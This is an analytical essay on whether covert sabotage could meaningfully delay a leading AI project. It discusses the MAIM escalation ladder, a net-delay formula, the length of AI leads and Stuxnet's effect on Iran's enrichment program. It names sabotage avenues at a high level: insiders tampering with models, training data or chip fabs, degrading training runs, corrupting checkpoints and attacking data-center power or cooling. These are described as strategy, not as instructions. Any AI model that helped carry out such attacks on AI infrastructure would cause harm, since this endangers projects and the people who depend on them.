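# Whether Covert Sabotage Can Meaningfully Delay a Fast AI Project

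## What covert degradation means and how an AI project is built

Covert degradation is secret interference that makes a project slower, or its results worse, without openly destroying it. States have tried it against weapons programs, most famously Iran's uranium enrichment, and since 2025 strategists have argued about whether a state could use it to slow a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) project enough to matter. A government that fears a rival's AI may not want to bomb data centers on the rival's soil, and may have no hope of building a better AI in time. Interference that nobody can trace back to it looks like an easier way to gain some months. The length of the delay depends on how far an attacker can go while still being able to deny involvement, and on how an AI project turns chips and electricity into a finished model.

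### Covert, clandestine and open action

Intelligence officials use "covert" more narrowly than its everyday meaning of "secret". The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as activity "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends that its role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". The sponsor hides its role, but the effects may be visible to everyone. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022), a report for Congress, includes the example of the 1953 coup in Iran, in which the government's fall was public but the CIA's role in organizing it was secret.

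A clandestine operation hides the activity itself. In 1971 the US Navy, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) set out to tap a Soviet communications cable on the floor of the Sea of Okhotsk. The taps were useful only while they stayed secret, and in 1980 Ronald Pelton, a former NSA analyst, revealed them to the Soviets.

Sabotage of an AI project could be covert, clandestine, or both. It works best if the target blames a poor result on bad luck, in which case the operation is both. If the target finds the tampering but cannot prove who did it, the operation is still covert. An operation is covert if its sponsor intends to hide its own role, even if that role is later exposed. DeVine cites William Colby, a former CIA director, who thought it safest to assume that the American role in any covert action would eventually come out. Congress seems to have assumed the same, since the law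 requires the president to keep a written plan for responding to unauthorized disclosure.

The American legal definition of covert action is narrower than the strategic one. Congress excluded "traditional military activities" from it, and the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 put clandestine military operations in cyberspace under that exception. An American military unit that secretly corrupted a rival's computers might therefore not be conducting covert action in law, though any strategist would call it covert. The broader definition is more useful for the question of delay. Under it, an operation is covert if its sponsor, whatever the country or agency, intends to be able to deny responsibility.

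An open attack is one in which the damage and the likely attacker are clear, whether it comes by missile or through a computer network. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon cloud data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reported that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted US military work. Amazon declined to comment on that claim. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that the data centers were still offline in mid-September. The damage and the attacker were clear, although the data centers served general cloud customers and none of the reporting describes them as sites for training AI.

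Covert degradation of computing long predates the AI race. In April 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported that researchers at the security company SentinelOne had found fast16, malware from 2005 that altered the results of high-precision calculation software. It spread between machines so that a whole facility would get equivalent wrong answers. This was presumably meant to make an engineer who reran a calculation on another computer see the same error and trust it. Fast16 is in some ways a closer precedent for AI than wrecked machinery, because training an AI model is itself a very long calculation, and an attacker might prefer that it finish with a bad answer rather than stop.

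### The MAIM ladder

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) brought sabotage to the center of the AI debate when it appeared in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state is threatened when a rival is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival may dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. They therefore expect states to disable such a project before it is complete, and they expect that prospect to deter states from trying to build superintelligence.

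They order the means of disabling a project by how visible and how dangerous they are:

1. Espionage: intelligence agencies quietly learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage: insiders, some of them under duress, tamper with the model, its training data or the factories that make its chips, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Overt cyberattack: hackers disrupt the cooling or power of data centers in a way that the target can see.
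4. Physical attack, which the authors call "kinetic": strikes on data centers or on the power plants that supply them. They think these are probably unnecessary.
5. Broader hostilities: large-scale attacks on many data centers, or threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's enrichment program. The two are alike in aim and method, but how much Stuxnet delayed Iran is disputed. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest that the method suits AI because training does not run exactly the same way twice, and even developers who make no mistakes find the outcome hard to predict. A disappointing model is therefore weak evidence of an attack.

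The ladder diagram puts theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on the same rung as degraded training. Theft may help the thief catch up, but it is not degradation, because the owner still has the model and loses no time from the theft itself. An attack's rung also depends on more than its target. The paper gives cooling and power systems as examples of targets for overt cyberattack, but it also lists both among the targets of a wider set of cyberattacks, some of which would leave few signs of intrusion. A cooling failure is covert if it passes for poor maintenance, but close to open attack if the intruder leaves traces all over the control system.

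This limits the covert rung but not the higher ones. An attacker who wants the target to suspect nothing has to keep the damage within what ordinary bad luck could cause. It can do more if it relies only on the target's inability to prove who was responsible, but then the target knows it is under attack and starts looking. Hendrycks and colleagues write that states may move up the ladder where subtlety proves too constraining. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) question whether even the whole range of sabotage could do enough damage for the deterrent to hold.

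### How a nuclear program makes its material

Much of the thinking about AI sabotage draws on nuclear history, and the comparison holds only if AI and nuclear projects are alike in the relevant ways.

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, and only about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, the slightly lighter form that a bomb needs. Enrichment raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for weapons. The standard enrichment machine is the gas centrifuge, a cylinder that spins uranium in gaseous form at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the middle a little richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge enriches the gas so little, engineers link them in cascades, with each stage feeding the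 next, and a plant runs thousands of centrifuges for months or years. The alternative is to produce plutonium in a reactor and chemically separate it from the spent fuel.

Either route requires the program to use a few slow, specialized plants. Scientists can work on the bomb's design in the meantime, but they can't build a weapon without the material.

### How an AI project makes a model

AI developers train models on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). Few companies can produce these chips, and the factories that make them, called fabs, are concentrated in Taiwan. Operators install tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centers, with fast networks between them and heavy equipment for power and cooling. A group of data centers on one site is called a campus, and the largest campuses draw about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The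 resulting processing capacity is called compute.

The first long stage of training is pretraining. A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which at the start are random, so that the model's output is noise. In pretraining the chips run huge quantities of text through the model, which at each point predicts the next fragment. An algorithm compares the prediction with the fragment that actually follows and works out, for every weight, which direction of change would have reduced the error. It then moves all the weights a small step that way:

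new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

The gradient lists how steeply the error rises as each weight increases. Subtracting it from the weights therefore moves each one in the direction that lowers the error. A training run repeats this step many times over weeks or months, on thousands of chips that must stay synchronized. Chips and cables often fail at that scale, so engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained model from which the run can restart.

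A pretrained model can continue a text plausibly but cannot yet carry out tasks reliably, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests or answering a mathematical question with a known answer. A scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful kinds of attempt more likely. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts, which separate copies of the model can do in parallel. Reinforcement learning therefore depends less than pretraining on a single large cluster of tightly connected chips.

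After more tuning and testing, the developer has a finished model, which is a file of weights. Anyone with that file, the software to run it and enough chips can use the model.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

At the coarsest level the two chains do look alike. Each has a quantity of work to get through and a stock of machines to do it, so that

time needed ≈ total work ÷ (machines running × output per machine)

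Whether the machines are centrifuges or chips, an attacker can reduce their number, reduce what each one does, or spoil finished work so that the operators have to repeat it. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. They argue that compute shapes a model's abilities much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield, and they cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the compute used for a model and its scores on standard tests. Those analyses compare many models, so they don't show what happens to one project that loses part of its compute for a while.

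| | Nuclear weapons program | AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Centrifuges, or a reactor and a separation plant | AI chips from a few fabs |
| Sites | A few specialized plants | Campuses and other data centers, under several companies |
| Slow step | Enrichment or plutonium production | Pretraining and reinforcement learning |
| Unfinished product | Partly enriched uranium | Checkpoints |
| Finished product | Kilograms of metal | A file of weights |

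The lower rows of the table show where the comparison fails. Enriched uranium can't be copied, but a checkpoint is a file that an operator can keep in several places, so destroying a hall full of chips need not destroy the months of work done on them. However, if someone has quietly corrupted a checkpoint, every backup of it is corrupt too. Finished models can also be copied. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a single AI that does first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, which its owner copies 10,000 times. If this sped up research even tenfold overall, they reckon, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. This scenario is conjecture, but it is the kind of fast project that worries them most.

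Compute is also easier to reassign than centrifuges. A centrifuge can only separate isotopes, whereas a company can switch chips from answering customers' questions to training, within the limits set by the chips' type and network connections. Ordinary cloud services give a rough idea of this flexibility. After the Iranian strikes, Amazon advised customers to move their work out of its Middle Eastern regions. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at Notre Dame, told the Associated Press in *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) that losing one data center would matter little to Amazon because others nearby take over, but that losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity. The comparison is only partial, because a training run that needs many thousands of connected chips is much harder to move than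 a website.

AI development is spread across more than one project, whereas Iran's enrichment plants belonged to a single state program. Hendrycks and colleagues already counted several "AI Manhattan Projects" under way in 2025, funded by some of the world's most powerful corporations. MIRI adds that the hardware may differ in make and is held by different operators, which makes it hard for any one attack to reach all of it. If a state slows the leading company, the runner-up in the same country may carry on. But the companies are commercial rivals, so one firm's idle chips don't help another unless a contract or a government makes them available. The firms also all depend on the same few chip factories.

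## How to judge whether a delay matters

An AI project continues while engineers repair a stopped data center, because researchers keep writing code and other sites keep training models. Gross delay is how long the damaged part of the project stays stopped or degraded. Net delay is how much later the whole project reaches its goal. Outsiders can often see the gross delay, since an outage has start and end dates, but a saboteur gains only from the net delay, which has to be estimated.

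### From gross to net delay

A crude formula separates the things to estimate:

net delay = T × d × b × (1 − r) + O − L

- T is the time for which the attack affects some part of the project.
- d is the depth of the degradation: 1 if the part stops completely, 0.1 if it runs at nine-tenths of its normal speed.
- b is the share of the project's progress that depends on that part.
- r is the share of the lost work that spare capacity replaces, meaning compute that the company can move to the project from elsewhere.
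- O is the security overhead, the time that the project loses to its own protective measures.
- L is the time that the project saves through lessons learned, for example by fixing a weakness that the attack exposed.

The direct delay is the product of the first four terms. Since d, b and (1 − r) all lie between 0 and 1, the direct delay can't be longer than T and is usually much shorter. O and L are not part of the product because they continue after the repair.

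In this example, all the inputs are assumed, not measured. An attack completely stops a campus for six weeks (T = 6, d = 1). Half of the project's progress depends on that campus (b = 0.5), and the company makes up 60 percent of the lost work elsewhere (r = 0.6). The direct delay is 6 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 weeks. The company then restricts access to its systems and adds checks to every change, which slows all its work by 5 percent for a year and adds 0.05 × 52 = 2.6 weeks. If the company learns nothing useful (L = 0), the net delay is 3.8 weeks.

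About two-thirds of that delay comes from the target's own reaction. An intrusion that broke nothing would still delay the project by 2.6 weeks if the target discovered it and reacted the same way. If the target mistakes the sabotage for bad luck, nobody tightens security, O is zero, and the delay is only 1.2 weeks.

The direct delay depends heavily on r. The same stoppage delays the project by 3 weeks with no spare capacity, but by only 0.3 weeks with 90 percent replacement. The speed of replacement also matters. If the company needs a week to move the work, the project loses 0.5 weeks during that first week and 1.0 over the other five, so the direct delay is 1.5 weeks instead of 1.2.

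Overhead from mistrust adds up over time, so it delays a very fast project less. If the project is only 13 weeks from its goal, a 5 percent slowdown adds 0.65 weeks, and the total delay in the example falls from 3.8 weeks to 1.85. The repair still takes six weeks.

What a company learns from an attack can cancel the delay. If the repair leads the company to fix a fault that had been wasting 8 percent of its working time, it gains about 4.2 weeks over the following year and ends up slightly ahead of where it would have been without the attack. That case is extreme, but net delay can be zero or negative under the formula.

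The term b is the hardest to estimate, partly because it changes from week to week. If all other work is waiting for one training run to finish, b for that run is close to 1. In a lull between runs, b for the same chips may be close to 0. A saboteur who can't see the project's schedule can expect only about the average value of b.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has published the closest thing to evidence on b. Its researchers spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI use accounted for around 80 percent of the acceleration. If both figures are right, and the old rate is 1, then the new rate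 is 2 and AI supplies 0.8 of the difference. Without its AI tools the company would drop back to 1.2, losing 0.8 out of 2, so b for those tools would be 0.4. Losing the tools for six weeks, with no substitute, would delay the company by 2.4 weeks.

METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Even if the 80 percent is correct, that range moves b from about 0.18 to 0.53, and METR regarded the 80 percent as very uncertain. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

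OpenAI's staff gave answers of a similar size to a different question. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, reports that the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. Survey answers about tools that people like are weak evidence, but these suggest that b for AI tools is neither trivial nor close to 1.

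### Repeated attacks

A saboteur can strike again, but the target learns. Suppose that the first attack causes a direct delay D, and that each later attack achieves only a fraction k of what the one before it achieved. If S is the total, then everything after the first attack adds up to k times S, so S = D + kS, and

D + kD + k²D + … = D ÷ (1 − k)

If the first attack delays the project by D = 1.2 weeks and each later attack causes k = 0.5 times the delay of the one before, the total delay approaches 2.4 weeks no matter how many attacks follow, and the first three cause 2.1 weeks of that. With k = 0.8 the limit is 6 weeks, but it takes ten attacks to reach 5.4 weeks.

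If each of ten attacks carries a 10 percent chance that the target can prove who was responsible, the chance that all ten stay deniable is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. So a campaign is most worthwhile against a target that learns slowly, but it also has to run long enough against that target that exposure becomes likely.

The sum covers only direct delay. Each discovery may also prompt new restrictions, which increase O while the direct effect shrinks. k could also exceed 1 if the attacker learns faster than the defender and does more damage each time, in which case the total has no upper limit.

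### How long the leads are

A lead is the time by which one project is ahead of its nearest rival. The best-known estimates come from the research group Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

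More recent estimates are similar. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* cited an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. It added that the gap could reach nine months because the United States has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies, and American developers have made it harder for rivals to train on their models' outputs.

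Other measures give a much narrower gap. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 percent of benchmark scores in October, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. Caixin Global (2026) reported a similar figure, 2.7 percent, from Stanford's AI Index in April. But a percentage gap in scores doesn't measure a lead in months. Bloomberg compared scores on a test called LiveBench, where a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek got 81.1 and Anthropic's best got 83.4. If those are percentages of a perfect score, the DeepSeek model falls short of perfect by about 14 percent more than Anthropic's does, which makes the gap look larger. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese.

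Even a lead stated in months depends on the method of measurement. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use, have lagged closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on its index. It also estimates that the frontier has risen 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Part of the trouble is that companies release models at intervals, so scores rise in jumps. The pseudonymous writer scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can date the lagging model against the nearest frontier model above it or the nearest one below it, and that one choice overestimates the lag while the other underestimates it. Fitting smooth curves to both sides and measuring the gap between them avoids this, but the answer then depends on the curves.

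The illustrative delay of 3.8 weeks is an eighth of a seven-month lead (about 30 weeks) and a little over a fifth of four months, the shortest gap that Epoch AI has recorded. To erase the whole seven-month lead through direct delay alone, with b = 0.5 and r = 0.6 as before, the saboteur would have to keep the campus shut for about 150 weeks, or nearly three years.

This treats each country as a single project. If the leading company slips by D weeks and the runner-up in the same country is g weeks behind it, the country's frontier slips by the smaller of D and g. A runner-up two weeks behind would cut the delay in the example from 3.8 weeks to 2. Tom's Hardware found the leading American model at 65 points and the leading Chinese one at 47 on an index from Artificial Analysis, with models from nearly every other Western laboratory in between. A saboteur in China would have to slow all of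 those laboratories at roughly the same time.

### What a week is worth

A delay of a given length matters more when progress is faster. If capability doubles every M months, a delay of t months leaves the target's capability lower than it would have been by a factor of 2^(t/M). For a delay of 3.8 weeks, or about 0.88 months, that factor is 2^(0.88/M).

| Capability doubles every | A delay of 3.8 weeks is a gap of | A lead of seven months is a gap of |
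|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.09-fold | 2-fold |
| 4 months | 1.16-fold | 3.4-fold |
| 1 month | 1.8-fold | 128-fold |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one. Faster progress makes each week of delay matter more, but it does the same for each week of the lead, so the delay is still an eighth of the lead in all three rows. Faster progress therefore helps a saboteur who wants the target to be less capable on a given date, but not one who wants to catch up.

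The four-month row is closest to current measurements. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is its latest update. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update shows that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a time horizon of about one working week, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. Taking a working week as 40 hours, a 1.16-fold gap is the difference between a model that can manage 40-hour tasks and one limited to 34-hour tasks.

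The seven-month row corresponds to METR's older estimate for 2019 to 2025. Nobody has measured a monthly doubling, which represents a scenario where AI systems take over most AI research. Some people close to the evidence take that scenario seriously. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. The article also found that most people in her field still expected such extreme risks in a few years rather than months.

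The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are least certain for long tasks, since METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks in January and estimated the rest.

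Equal multiples of the time horizon don't always represent equal gains in ability, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. A model could therefore get from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so doublings at today's horizons are more uniform steps than the early part of the trend would suggest.

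A bigger doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble the work that moves a project forward. METR's update included some tasks that call for judgment, such as designing new tests of AI, but its staff found none of the models' tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that company data show far shorter horizons in real work. He also argues that the horizon at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

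OpenAI's own figures don't rule out either view. In March its agents succeeded on an estimated 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October they succeeded on 35 percent of tasks twice as long, so the task length at a fixed success rate clearly more than doubled in seven months. In October, doubling the task length cut the success rate from 46 percent to 35. If the next doubling cuts it by about as much, the length at which agents succeed 23 percent of the time roughly quadrupled over those seven months, which is close to METR's pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. These success rates are well below the 80 percent that Naam uses, and progress at the two levels may differ.

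METR's findings at Anthropic suggest judging a delay by the progress lost as well as the time. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. On that estimate, losing 3.8 weeks today means losing as much progress as the company used to make in seven. But the estimate depends on the data and method used. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other analysis choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

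A delay of this size would be hard to see from outside. At 14 points a year, 3.8 weeks is about one point on Epoch AI's index, while the 90 percent confidence interval for OpenAI's o1 alone spans 2.8 points (140.9 to 143.7). On Anthropic's steeper trend of about 29 points a year, the delay is about 2 points. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who redrew METR's graph noticed gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between unreleased Anthropic models and public ones of the same date, almost as much as the 2 points lost to sabotage. Such variation helps the saboteur stay hidden, but it may also prevent them from ever learning whether the operation worked.

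### What the time could be for

A laggard that wants to catch up through sabotage must delay the leader by the whole lead, about four to nine months on current estimates, while continuing its own work at full speed. If the leader's AI is speeding up its research and the laggard has nothing comparable, the lead grows during the campaign, so the delay must be longer than the original lead.

Copying a stolen model is quick, but gaining access to it may take months or years, or never succeed. Sabotage makes theft harder, because the restrictions that cause most of the delay in the example, such as limits on who may touch the systems, also protect the weights. A state that is close to stealing the model therefore has reason not to sabotage the project, while a state without access to it loses little by doing so. A stolen copy loses value over time, since at the current pace the frontier's time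 horizon doubles within about four months.

International negotiations are slow. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. Iran and six world powers took twenty months to move from an interim nuclear agreement in November 2013 to a final one in July 2015. In twenty months, capability would double five times at the current pace and twenty times in the monthly scenario. A four-week delay might be enough for an emergency summit, or for a mutual pause while talks begin. A treaty would also need a way to check that both sides comply, and Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* still lists verification technology among the things governments should hurry to develop.

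Sabotage by a laggard could also make the leader less willing to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that American companies can slow their work only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects will pull ahead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. If the leader doesn't know how large a lead it needs, losing four weeks of it to a suspected Chinese attack is more likely to make it speed up than pause. A leader that sabotages a laggard widens its lead and might use it to go more carefully, though Qian's interviews give little reason to count on that.

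A delay of a few weeks looks most useful for preparing defenses. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, a June 2026 executive order gave American officials 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme under which the government can examine powerful models for 30 days before release. The example's 3.8 weeks are about 27 days, nearly as long as that examination period. A government that learned what a rival's model could do might use the time to protect its most exposed networks, if it had people and plans ready.

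A delay often doesn't matter. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a large advance in carrying out cyberattacks on their own, the American government was "largely unprepared" despite more than a year of warning, according to the think tank IFP. If a year of warning produced so little, four weeks gained through sabotage would probably produce less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), by two researchers at the American policy research organization RAND, recommends building resilience and countermeasures without trying to restrict the pace of AI. Those measures would be useful whether or not a delay came.

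Another RAND study, Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once somebody has demonstrated a capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more actors find it worth having. Export controls and rules on cloud access raise the cost but don't stop it from falling, so they become less effective even if the policy never changes. Sytsma concludes that they "buy a limited window of time".

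If the cost of a capability halves every year, a control that doubles the cost delays an actor by one year, and each further doubling adds another year. This is a rough calculation and not Sytsma's own. Covert sabotage also raises a project's costs, so it should have a similar effect. However, Sytsma's actors are following a path that somebody else has already opened, while the most likely target of sabotage is the leading project, which has no pioneer to learn from. Delaying it may therefore also delay the projects that would have copied it, at least until a runner-up reaches the same capability.

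Sytsma would use the window to put safeguards further downstream, above all controls on the other inputs that someone needs to cause harm with an AI capability, because those inputs may stay scarce after the models have spread. A saboteur with no such plan would face the same model 3.8 weeks later.

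## What Stuxnet did to Iran's enrichment program

Estimates of net delay usually rest on guesses, because sabotaged projects seldom publish their output. Stuxnet is a partial exception because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, kept visiting Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz while the worm was active. Their quarterly reports record how many cascades were running and how much enriched uranium they produced. Published estimates still range from a delay of five years or more to a net benefit for Iran.

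### A worm designed to do limited damage

Most accounts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) writes that President George W. Bush wanted an alternative to diplomacy and to supporting an Israeli air strike. American and Israeli agencies then spent several years planning and simulating the operation before the malware reached Natanz.

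In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, distinguishes two versions of the worm. Somebody uploaded a copy of the first to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but nobody understood it at the time. It interfered with the system that protects cascades from excess gas pressure. Higher pressure strains the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside the centrifuges, and wears them out early. Meanwhile, the worm showed operators normal readings it had recorded earlier. The second version, from 2009, was cruder. It ran the rotors about a third too fast for 15 minutes, then about a month later slowed them almost to a standstill and sped them up again. Rotors vibrate at certain speeds and can break when passing through them.

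Langner thinks the attackers deliberately avoided a catastrophe. The first version could have let the pressure rise until the uranium gas turned solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Instead the code monitored the machines closely, apparently so it could stop the attack before causing such damage. The second version did not interfere with the protection system, although the attackers already had code that could disable it.

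Stuxnet's disguise depended on the fact that Iran's centrifuges already broke often. The standard model, the IR-1, is an obsolete European design that Iran never ran reliably, and the plant coped by making new machines faster than the old ones broke. A small rise in failures would look like more bad workmanship, but a large one would not. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials close to the IAEA who put the normal failure rate at up to 10 percent a year. About 5,900 centrifuges were spinning in August 2009, which implies up to 50 ordinary failures a month. Attackers who only doubled that rate would have needed at least 20 months to break 1,000 machines.

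The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer, whose work Aanonsen reviews, sees this as a general constraint. He argues that such an operation can gain speed, intensity or control only at the expense of the other two, and he later added secrecy to the list. Jason Healey, another scholar of cyber conflict, replies that results have been modest so far because states have been willing to risk little, and that repeated operations may add up. Stuxnet's second version fits Maschmeyer's view. Its makers designed it to spread by itself, perhaps because they had lost their direct route into the plant, and a small Belarusian antivirus company noticed it in 2010. The stealthier first version had gone unrecognized for years.

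The preparation was slow and expensive. Langner reasons that the makers must have tested the worm on a working cascade filled with uranium gas, because empty centrifuges react quite differently. Broad, Markoff and Sanger (2011), in *Stuxnet virus sets back Iran's clock*, reported that Israel had tested the worm at its Dimona nuclear site on centrifuges virtually identical to Iran's. The 2007 sample predates the main wave of breakages by at least two years, and planning began even earlier. Slayton (2016), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, uses Stuxnet to argue that judging whether cyberspace favors attackers requires weighing an operation's value against its cost to both sides, and that attackers lose some of their advantage when the target is physical machinery.

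With an AI lead of about seven months, a saboteur who needed several years to prepare would have to start before knowing which company would be ahead or what equipment it would be using. Iran's plant changed slowly, but Langner notes that Iran still altered the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the first version of Stuxnet useless.

### What the inspectors counted

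Albright and colleagues, at the Institute for Science and International Security in Washington, compiled the IAEA's figures for three sections of the plant, called modules A24, A26 and A28. Each had room for 18 cascades of 164 centrifuges. A24 ran well throughout. Iran was still installing centrifuges in A28 and had not yet fed any uranium into it. In A26, the number of cascades enriching uranium fell from 12 in June 2009 to six by November.

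| Date of count | A26: enriching | A26: under vacuum, no uranium | A26: centrifuges disconnected | All three modules: enriching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| November 2, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 24 |
| January 31, 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 23 |
| May 24, 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 24 |
| August 28, 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 23 |

Cascades under vacuum usually keep spinning, so in November 2009 Iran was running most of A26 empty. By the end of January it had disconnected centrifuges in 11 cascades, which held 1,804 machines in total. Albright and colleagues infer that about 1,000 centrifuges broke and that Iran replaced them. IAEA camera footage supports this. *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* (Warrick, 2011) reports that the cameras recorded workers hauling away many crates of broken equipment over the six months from late 2009 to the spring.

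A thousand failures in six months is more than three times the normal rate, but a smaller share of the plant than some reports suggest. Broad and colleagues wrote that the worm had wiped out roughly a fifth of Iran's centrifuges, whereas Albright and colleagues put the loss at a little over a tenth. The two figures are probably based on different totals, since Iran had installed 8,692 centrifuges by November 2009 but was enriching uranium with only about 4,600 in August. The United States Institute of Peace's *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks* cites an estimate that 2,000 IR-1s had broken at the plant since it started in 2007, so the thousand suspicious failures made up about half of all breakages.

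Between November 2009 and January 2010, when the 11 cascades went out of service, the number enriching in A26 stayed at six. The disconnected cascades must therefore have come, wholly or mostly, from the 12 that were already spinning empty. Breaking idle machines does not reduce uranium output. The loss of output came earlier, between June and November 2009, when six cascades stopped enriching. Nobody outside Iran knows why. The worm may already have been damaging them, and Iran may have withdrawn the uranium as a precaution. If so, the worm deprived the plant of six working cascades for about ten months, because A26 had only six enriching at every count from November 2009 to August 2010. If Iran idled them for some other reason, the worm mostly broke machines that were producing nothing.

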